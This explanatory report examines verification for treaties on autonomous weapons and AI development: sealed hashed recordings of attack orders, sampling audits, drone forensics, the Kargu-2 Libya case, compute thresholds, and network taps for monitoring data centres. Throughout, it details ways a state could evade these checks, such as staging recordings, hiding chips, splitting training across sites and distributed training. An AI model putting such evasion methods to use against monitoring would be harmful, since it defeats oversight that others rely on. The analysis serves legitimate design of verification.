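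A small device at the console calculates a hash of that stretch of the recording and adds a time stamp. The two form a "use of force identifier", which would expose any later change to the recording. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" rather than a black box, because anyone could examine its hardware and software.

The weapon has its own glass box, which detects a missile launch or gunshot, records the time, and stores a hash of the weapon's data. The console also sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores it as evidence that the weapon and console were in contact.

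The console's time stamp has to be earlier than the weapon's, since an order cannot cause a shot that has already happened. If an operator orders a launch at 14:03:07.2 and the drone's recorder detects the launch at 14:03:07.9, the order could have caused it. If the console's stamp instead read 14:03:09, the drone would have fired about a second before the operator approved the attack.

This comparison needs accurate clocks. A cheap quartz clock can gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day, so after one day the clocks in two boxes could differ by more than three seconds. Setting both clocks an hour before the attack would keep the difference to about 0.15 seconds. Even with perfect clocks, the time stamps show only that the order came first. A program could wait for an order to attack one truck and then attack another.

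Inspectors from the treaty organisation would collect the identifiers during regular visits and check that the boxes still worked. In his 2024 version of the scheme, Altmann adds that states could gather the identifiers on a national server, from which the organisation could download them more often. He rejects live monitoring because it could interfere with operations and give the enemy useful information. The organisation would have to protect the time stamps in its database, because they would show how often each console had ordered an attack. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into the database would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes.

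Once the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the original recording, hashes it and compares the result with the hash it already holds. Altmann expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. The console would then have to hash each part of the recording separately, because a single hash can only confirm the whole.

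Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. Storage is cheap. One minute of video from three cameras takes about 110 megabytes at ordinary quality, so the recordings of 5,000 attacks would fit on a portable drive. The glass boxes are a bigger expense for drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

### Auditing a sample of attacks

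Suppose a state carries out 5,000 attacks in a year, 50 of them autonomous. By the formula inspectors would use to sample declared drones, auditing 100 attacks chosen at random gives a 64% chance of including at least one autonomous attack, and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. If each audit takes one analyst three working days, 300 audits would take four or five analysts a year.

These figures assume that auditors recognise every autonomous attack they examine. If 40 of the 50 have false recordings that convince the auditors, they can detect only the other ten, and the chance that 300 audits find at least one falls to 46%.

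Missing recordings also help a state to cheat. Suppose a state carries out 5,000 attacks a year, equipment failures normally destroy the recordings of 100, and the state deletes the recordings of its 50 autonomous attacks. In a sample of 300 attacks, auditors would expect to find nine recordings missing instead of six. An honest state's sample would have nine or more missing about one year in seven, so finding nine would be weak evidence of cheating. The organisation could require a list of all missing recordings before it chose its sample. A rise from 100 to 150 across all 5,000 attacks would be hard to attribute to chance, although the state might still blame a change in the fighting.

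Random audits can reveal repeated autonomous attacks, but they would probably miss a single one. With 300 audits, any given attack has only a 6% chance of being chosen. Altmann therefore also wants audits on challenge when a particular attack raises doubts. Doubts could arise from a reaction that seems too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. He suggests that investigators also collect witness accounts and search the internet.

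### Attacks that leave a poor record

Many small drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, along with any box on board. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station before impact, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still have to be worked out. One difficulty is that both halves of the evidence would then come from equipment the owner holds, with no separate record on the weapon for comparison.

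Inspectors would also have no surviving box that could reveal an attack missing from the station's records. They could still compare the records with the number of drones left. If a state started with 2,000 registered drones and now has 800, it has used or lost 1,200. If its stations hold recordings of 700 attacks by single drones, it would have to explain the other 500. It might say that they crashed or that the enemy jammed them, and inspectors could rarely prove otherwise.

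Jamming can also leave records incomplete even when a human ordered the attack. If the link fails just after the order reaches the drone, the console's identifier may not arrive. A stricter design would prevent the drone from attacking until its box had stored the identifier, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link. Radio jamming does not affect the link to a drone that trails an optical fibre, so a treaty could reasonably require complete records from such drones.

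With terminal guidance, the recording at the operator's console may end before impact. Suppose an operator marks a truck and the link fails eight seconds before the drone hits. At 20 metres a second, the drone covers the last 160 metres with no one watching. The recording would be the same whether the drone ran a permitted program, which would keep following the marked truck, or a forbidden one, which could attack any nearby vehicle once the truck was marked.

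Auditors could compare the marked target with video from another drone or with the damage on the ground. One mismatch might be a tracking error, but if 30 of 100 drones hit something other than the marked target, the owner would have to show that poor tracking software was the cause.

Unregistered weapons fall outside the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a workshop can assemble a small drone from civilian parts without fitting a glass box. If investigators recover such a drone, the missing box is evidence of a violation whether or not a human ordered the attack, but they would still have to show which side launched it.

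A state could also stage its recordings. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the recording since the box sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. The easiest deception may be to have a soldier sit at the console and press the button whenever the program turns on a light. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

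The time stamp makes forgery harder, because the state must have the false recording ready at the moment of the attack. The recording must also match the weapon's own data. Auditors could look for one operator's key in use at two consoles at once, or for an operator who apparently worked for 30 hours without a break. They could also check for unnaturally regular delays between the appearance of a target and the order to attack. These checks would catch careless forgeries, but a well-run operation with real soldiers at every console might pass them all. Altmann says researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

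Finally, a state may refuse to hand over a recording. Because the organisation already has the identifier, the state cannot credibly deny that the recording existed, but it can say that it lost the file or that the video would reveal the quality of its sensors. The treaty would need to specify when a refusal counts as a violation. Otherwise, a state with something to hide would do better to refuse than to risk a forgery.

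### Whether a recorded order reflects a human judgement

An authentic recording of a human order may show little about who chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and otherwise to hold fire. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most modern weapons, since even an ordinary radar processes its data before anyone sees it.

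A recording can show what the operator saw, for how long, and what they did next. Suppose the screen shows a box labelled "military vehicle, 94%", and the operator approves 60 such targets in an hour without opening any other image. The operator ordered every attack, but the software made nearly all the choices. An operator who checks earlier images and rejects one target in five is more clearly exercising judgement. A high approval rate alone does not prove a lack of judgement, because good software should propose mostly valid targets.

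The 2026 war in Iran shows why this matters. On 28 February, the first day of US and Israeli strikes, an attack destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). By September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

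Press investigations broadly agree that the Pentagon was working with outdated information. Citing Military Times, Wan and colleagues write that Palantir's AI platform, the Maven Smart System, had processed old data that still classified the site as a military compound. The school had been there for more than a decade. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

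It is less clear what the people involved decided for themselves. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Wan and colleagues write that the humans were in effect deferring to the machine. Neither statement rests on published records of the decision. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

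If Petraeus is right, the strike would have complied with a rule that a human must order each attack. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which people aim before launch, and a sealed recording would show somebody giving the order. But if the order was based on Maven's recommendation, the strike would have violated Gubrud and Altmann's stricter standard.

To tell the difference, auditors would need to know how old the images were, when anyone had last checked the site's entry, and how long the reviewers had spent on it. The recording would therefore have to start with the software's recommendation, perhaps days before the order. This longer recording would reveal much more about how the military chooses its targets, so governments would be more reluctant to share it.

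The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may catch errors like the one at Minab. But a person approving a target may then be relying on one AI system to recommend it and another to check it, so auditors would need records from both.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

When a state will not share its records, investigators can use drone forensics, the subject of Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*. In an essay based on that article, Kallenborn argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on how armies use them in combat rather than on production. He points out that simple autonomous weapons require only basic programming skills and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

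One clue is reaction time. Suppose a truck drives out from under some trees and a drone turns towards it 0.1 seconds later. A remote operator would have to see the truck in a slightly delayed video, decide to attack it and move the controls, which would take longer. Several such turns on film would suggest that a computer was choosing the targets.

However, a permitted drone may turn just as quickly to follow a truck that an operator has already marked. Investigators would need footage of the drone switching to a new target, and evidence that the operator had not already marked that target. The owner could also program a two-second delay to imitate a human operator, which would matter little against parked trucks. Reaction time is more useful as evidence in fast fights, where a delay would remove much of the advantage of autonomy.

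The size of a swarm is another clue. Kallenborn considers it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack together, though the drones could be following routes set before launch. A change in the swarm's behaviour in response to events is therefore better evidence of autonomy than its size.

Recent tests in Turkey weaken this clue further. STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) describes a single operator controlling 20 of the company's Kargu attack drones. The drones flew to the area by themselves, split into groups for three targets, and attacked together on one command. In the earlier example of a state with 100 control stations, an attack by 400 drones looked suspicious because each station could fly only one drone. If each station could control 20, the state would need only 20 stations.

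As in the earlier example of forty trucks, the legality of such an attack depends on whether the treaty allows one order to cover a group of targets. Counting drones and operators is therefore not enough to show whether the attack was legal.

Recovered drones can provide more direct evidence. Their memory may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and the flight software may have logged the operator's commands. If the log shows that a drone turned towards a new target and dived without a command, the computer was probably in control. Kallenborn notes that investigators often have reference data for commercial drones but not for military ones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

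The drones that investigators recover may not be typical, because the ones that worked as intended have usually exploded. The enemy also often obtains the drones and has a motive to alter the log or plant a false one. Investigators could reduce the risk of tampering by copying the memory in front of witnesses from both sides or a neutral organisation and hashing the copy immediately, but this would not reveal changes made before they arrived.

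Investigators can also look for a radio receiver or an AI chip, as inspectors would in an intact drone, but a part missing from a wreck may have broken off in the crash. Kallenborn also mentions intercepted orders and an army's policies, doctrine and training. An intercepted order to switch a unit's drones to autonomous mode could be decisive, but governments are often unwilling to publish intercepts because this reveals what they can listen to.

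### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known suspected autonomous attack took place during Libya's civil war. On 27 March 2020, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. The Panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

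News outlets around the world reported this as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The Panel wrote only that conventional armed drones "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the retreating forces, and it did not identify any particular strike by Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. An analysis from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that it is unclear whether the attacks took place without a link to an operator. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

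The evidence behind the Panel's account was also thin. For that part of the report, it listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by the French site Theatrum Belli, notes that the Panel gathered its information mostly from a distance because of the war and the COVID-19 pandemic. It also questions how anyone could establish that the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio communications. The Panel was mainly concerned with the embargo, and it was definite in holding Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya.

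Turkish officials denied that the drones had chosen their own targets. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the armed forces had clear procedures for giving the final order and humans also controlled the flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he acknowledged that Turkey was technically able to field an autonomous version. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, also insisted that an operator had to press a button, The EurAsian Times reported.

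Turkish military sources gave a slightly different account, reported in *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over ‘killer robots’* (Gürcan, 2021). They confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, but said that the drones flew autonomously only to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. Their account matches Demir's on the final decision but not on the flight. The difference may only be loose wording, and nobody has published records that would resolve it.

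*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that it is impossible to say whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Witnesses on the ground could not have seen whether the drone had a link to an operator. The article gives little weight to the manufacturer's advertising, or to denials by governments that may have something to hide. Kallenborn similarly concluded in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the weapon can attack people autonomously, but that it is not known whether anyone used it that way.

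STM's later advertising does not show which mode the Kargu's operators used in Libya either, because it describes what the drones could do six years after that offensive. In May 2026, after 20 Kargu drones attacked targets in a Turkish military exercise, Güleryüz praised their "fully autonomous destruction of targets". According to the company's statement (STM, 2026), the drones detected and classified targets by themselves, with a single operator in control.

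Better evidence could have narrowed the possibilities:

| Evidence | What it could have shown | What would have remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage at the site of a strike | That a Kargu-2 had exploded there | Which mode it was in |
| Radio recordings from the area | Whether a drone had contact with an operator during its final dive | Whether an operator had marked the target before contact ended |
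| The memory of a drone that failed to explode | Its mode, its video and the last command it received | How the other drones operated, and whether anyone had altered the data |
| A sealed recording from the control station | The target on the screen and a human order to attack it | Whether the recording was staged, and what the drone did after the order |

The strongest evidence would have been a drone's memory together with the matching recording from its control station. If both showed that an operator had marked a particular truck and ordered the attack, it would have been very hard to argue that the drone had acted autonomously in that strike. If the memory showed that the drone had searched an area and chosen a truck without an order, Turkey's denial would have been wrong for at least one attack.

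A treaty might not have produced this evidence, because Turkey would have had to register drones it was sending to Libya in violation of an embargo. The Panel also complained that Turkey had not answered its questions about arms supplies in any detail. But Altmann suggests states could use sealed recordings voluntarily even before a treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. If operators did choose every target in Libya, Turkey could have used such recordings to support its denial.

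## Limiting AI capability through computing power

Proposals to limit AI capability often restrict computing power because inspectors can count it, even though governments are worried about what the finished model can do. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and enough electricity for a town, so it is easier to detect than a drone switching to a forbidden program, which can happen without anyone outside the drone's base noticing.

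Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer to restrict dangerous AI development directly, but they think researchers understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule. They therefore use the amount of compute in a training run as a rough proxy, though they doubt it will remain good enough.

### What a threshold of 10^26 operations means

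The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips and how fast they work:

time = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 chips would need about 29 days.

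Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. Inspectors who visit every three months have three chances to catch the 289-day run before it ends. They could easily miss the 29-day run, but that run needs a data centre drawing 140 megawatts, which would take a year or more to build.

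The treaty also has to specify which operations count toward the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a state trains a model with 9 × 10^25, then trains it further with another 9 × 10^25 a month later. If the rule counts each run separately, both are legal, even though the model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train. The rule should therefore count all the operations used to produce the final weights.

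The computing power counted toward a limit includes that used in the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, in *pretraining*, and later attempts tasks such as writing code, in *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever led to success. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A threshold that counted only pretraining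 would have missed that improvement.

### Finding large data centres

Scher and Thiergart organise verification around three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are authentic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for the first two goals. Other countries can use the first five methods in the table without the suspected state's permission. The next three require access to its sites, and the last two require agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

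| Method | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal imagery | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| Customs data | A surge in imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
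| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and projects | Keep teams small and secretive |
| Data centre inspections | The number and type of chips | Hide hardware, or falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Forbidden code or training | Move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Where chips are | Fake the location |
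| Reports sent by chips | A forbidden use | Alter the chip's built-in software |

Satellite images can give an upper limit on a data centre's size, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat that the cooling equipment has to remove. If an image shows 40 cooling units that can each remove one megawatt, the building can hold at most about 28,600 AI chips, which would take 101 days to perform 10^26 operations. But the image does not show whether the building contains any AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and expect that only a small fraction house AI chips.

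Electricity records have the same weakness. Economists already compare China's reported growth with its energy use, and Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's operations from its energy use in a similar way. They acknowledge that the method is unproven and may detect only large violations. A big aluminium smelter can draw 500 megawatts, so 10,000 chips hidden on its site would increase its consumption by less than 3%.

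Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips, but they think searching for buildings may work if the concern is data centres with more than 50,000 chips. A site of that size would draw about 70 megawatts and perform 10^26 operations in 58 days.

A treaty would probably exempt small data centres to save inspectors' time, but a state could exploit the exemption by linking several small centres. If inspectors ignored sites with fewer than 5,000 chips, a state could connect twenty sites with 4,900 each. Together, these sites could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 days if the links between them did not slow the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

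Whistleblowers may reveal AI projects that satellites miss. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. The firm paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. If each person on a secret AI project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 78% with 300 people but 14% with 30. The chance per person would be much lower in a country that imprisons whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff, so that employees don't have to find a way to contact inspectors.

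Factory visits are better suited to chips than to drones, because Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor space and the number of machines that print circuits onto silicon.

There is a less encouraging precedent for relying on reports sent by chips. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow down. Nvidia soon released software that accidentally removed the restriction on one model, and by mid-2022 miners could bypass it completely. A government could put far more effort into defeating such a restriction than the miners did.

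### Slow connections as a barrier to training

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training a large model. They could examine records of what the chips have done. Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical barrier that requires no access to the owner's code. The chips would work in pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections within each pod but connections between pods that are too slow for training.

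The proposal relies on the fact that training a large model moves far more data in and out of each pod than running a finished one. In a common training method, each pod holds a copy of the model and trains it on different examples. After each step, the pods have to combine their results by exchanging an adjustment for every weight. When a pod runs a finished model, only the user's text and the model's reply have to pass in and out.

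Scher and Thiergart use Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, as an example. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments from each training step total about 810 gigabytes. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. A pod running the model reads up to 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 17 bits per token, this requires 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training.

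A state could narrow the gap with *distributed training*, meaning methods for training one model across poorly connected sites. In one method, each pod takes many steps before the pods combine their results. Researchers have made this work with 500 steps between exchanges on a small model, and with 125 steps and a slight loss of performance on a model of 1.1 billion weights. Another method compressed the adjustments 117-fold without harming the further training of an existing model. If each method cuts traffic a hundredfold and the savings multiply, training would need only about 13 megabytes a second.

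Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction, which is enough for running the model but about a hundred times too slow for this lower-bandwidth kind of training. At that speed, the 289-day run would take around 79 years. The slowdown could be larger or smaller in practice, because they derive the limit from rough assumptions and the compression result comes from adjusting a finished model rather than training one from scratch.

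A state could also split the model itself, giving each pod a few of its layers, but the pods would then have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Under the same limit, a model designed for this purpose could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the state compressed the traffic a hundredfold. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

The limit would also hinder legitimate work. At 125 kilobytes a second, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. A state could exchange adjustments during these transfers, so inspectors would need to control how long they lasted. A one-megabyte image takes eight seconds to leave the pod, so 128 expensive chips could deliver only about seven images a minute. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting some pods to text and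 letting others work with images under closer supervision.

Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye, and cameras could monitor them between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such a system could be ready in less than two years. But a state that expelled the inspectors could replace the slow equipment and reconnect the pods with fast cables, perhaps within days. Other governments would get a clear warning but have little time to respond.

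### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A bandwidth limit and a threshold of 10^26 operations both assume that a dangerous model needs a very large training run. Improvements in algorithms steadily weaken that assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, then fitted the equation

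capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute improves capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Data from three generations of Llama models gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

After two years at this rate, training an equally capable model takes 1/36 as much computation. The 10,000 chips that once needed 289 days can do it in eight. A state that trained up to the limit of 10^26 operations would get a model as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations when the treaty began.

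The figure of six is very uncertain. Estimates of k from the three Llama generations imply anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year, so the run two years later could take anywhere from 289 days to less than three hours. Ho and colleagues also assume that the requirement falls equally fast for small and large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, a state with a small hidden cluster would gain less from new algorithms than the average suggests.

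Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the erosion of compute limits is well under way. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models in the world at the time. According to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that these totals include the later stages of training.

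In the same discussion, backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, and another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov's objection is sound, but a treaty limit of 10^26 today would still leave many leading models unrestricted.

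A fixed threshold on training compute would slow AI progress, but it would not keep capability below a set level. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year. On their central estimate, a cap on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress by a little under half. This could be worthwhile if governments mainly want more time.

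### A threshold that falls over time

The table shows how far negotiators would have to lower the compute threshold to keep capability at the same level if the compute needed to reach that level falls sixfold each year.

| Years after the treaty begins | Threshold, in operations | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips that reach it in 90 days | Power those chips draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 289 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
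| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 890 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

Lowering the computing threshold over time would keep the rule meaningful but make violations increasingly easy to hide. Inspectors would look for a large industrial site in the first year, but by the third they would have to find 150 chips that use about as much power as a large supermarket. Satellites and electricity records would then be almost useless, so inspectors would depend on chip registries, factory records and informants.

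The bandwidth limit would also weaken, because a single pod of 128 chips would eventually be enough without exchanging any data with other pods. Such a pod needs about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. A pod that started two years later could reach the same capability in 21 months, and one that started three years later could do so in about 105 days. Inspectors would have to reduce the size of the pods, which would make it harder to run large models efficiently.

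The falling threshold would eventually cover models that have already been released. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model and published its weights in 2024. The threshold would fall below that figure within the first year and to less than a thirteenth of it after two years. Since anyone may already have a copy, the treaty would have to exempt such models or ban them with no way to recall the copies. If it exempted them, it would also have to cover their further training. Otherwise, a state could start from an exempted model and need far fewer new operations than if it trained one from scratch.

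Negotiators would also need to agree on the rate of decline. If they lower the threshold sixfold a year, after two years it will be four times too strict if the requirement has fallen only threefold a year, or four times too lax if it has fallen twelvefold a year. Each government would have an incentive to favor the estimate that suited its own companies.

A similar argument has begun within the United States. Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's remarks. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold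 of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure four days later that most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

A single cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about fifteen months of sixfold annual progress. A treaty that takes years to negotiate and ratify would need a formula for further cuts, or a technical committee with the power to make them. McCandlish also argues that regulators should consider a model's actual capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research, as well as the size of a training run.

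### Compute for experiments and for running models

A limit on single training runs does not restrict most of a leading company's computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers.

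Experiments matter because they produce the better algorithms that erode a threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If an agreement cut research compute to a tenth while labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 35% of its former speed. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules restricting research compute. The exponents are rough estimates, but the argument helps explain why a company whose gains come mostly from algorithms still buys so many chips.

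Labour in this equation can come from people or AI. A company that ran ten times as many automated researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 3.5, enough to cancel the effect of the cut in research compute. Running existing models can therefore speed up the development of new ones even without a large training run.

Running finished models can also replace part of the training. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to use most of their compute to have existing models write high-quality examples for training new ones. This only involves running finished models, so a bandwidth limit would not prevent it. A threshold on training compute would also miss it, unless the treaty counted the operations used to produce the examples. Inspectors would then have to trace where the training data came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

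The number of copies of a model that a state can run may matter as much as the model's quality. Scher and Thiergart cite figures in which 16 chips running Llama generate about 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips could run 62,500 copies, each generating ten tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types. If the model were good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, the state would have a large hacking force without training a new model.

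An agreement could instead limit the total number of AI chips a state may operate. Wasil and colleagues include a maximum computing capacity among the rules that inspectors might have to check. This limit would cover training, experiments and running models, and inspectors could check it by counting chips, without deciding which operations belonged to which run. A limit of 100,000 chips would still allow a run of 10^26 operations every 29 days, but the state could not use the same chips for anything else during the run.

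A low ceiling on computing power would heavily burden the states that accepted it, because it would restrict medical research and office software along with dangerous projects. Governments are more likely to accept a high ceiling combined with rules on what the chips may do. Inspectors would then need a way to tell which models the chips are running.

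## Verifying which model runs in a data centre and with what settings

Inspectors may count every chip in a data centre and still not know what the chips are being used for. The weights of a large model take up about two terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second network link can deliver in under three minutes. An operator could use the same 10,000 chips to answer customers' questions with an approved model in the morning and to search foreign networks for weaknesses with a forbidden one in the afternoon. The chips would stay in place, and the building might draw about the same amount of power.

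An inspector who could read everything the chips processed would notice the switch, but would also see the owner's weights, code and customers' messages. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya proposes a way to check the work without exposing those secrets. Cankaya assumes that two rival states each distrust any chip the other has made. The system should fit existing data centres and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, because Cankaya considers totals, such as the number of operations or the share used for training, too coarse to catch a hidden violation.

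### Recording the traffic without reading it

Chips that serve a model must receive requests and send back answers. If every data cable into the building passes through a monitoring point, and guards, cameras and radio sensors rule out other routes, the traffic on those cables is a record of the chips' work.

A splitter on each cable copies the light to a small device called a network tap, which hashes the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The owner stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what each stretch contains, such as a request to a particular model and its answer. If the owner later alters the stored traffic, the inspectors can tell because it no longer matches the hashes.

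The owner will worry that the inspectors' tap might send more than hashes, so a second splitter, on the tap's outgoing cable, gives the owner a copy of everything that leaves it. The owner recomputes the hashes and would notice any extra data. The owner's equipment then re-sends the hashes at times the tap cannot control, so that the tap cannot signal through timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the owner has not changed the hashes. Both sides have to trust only simple parts such as the splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

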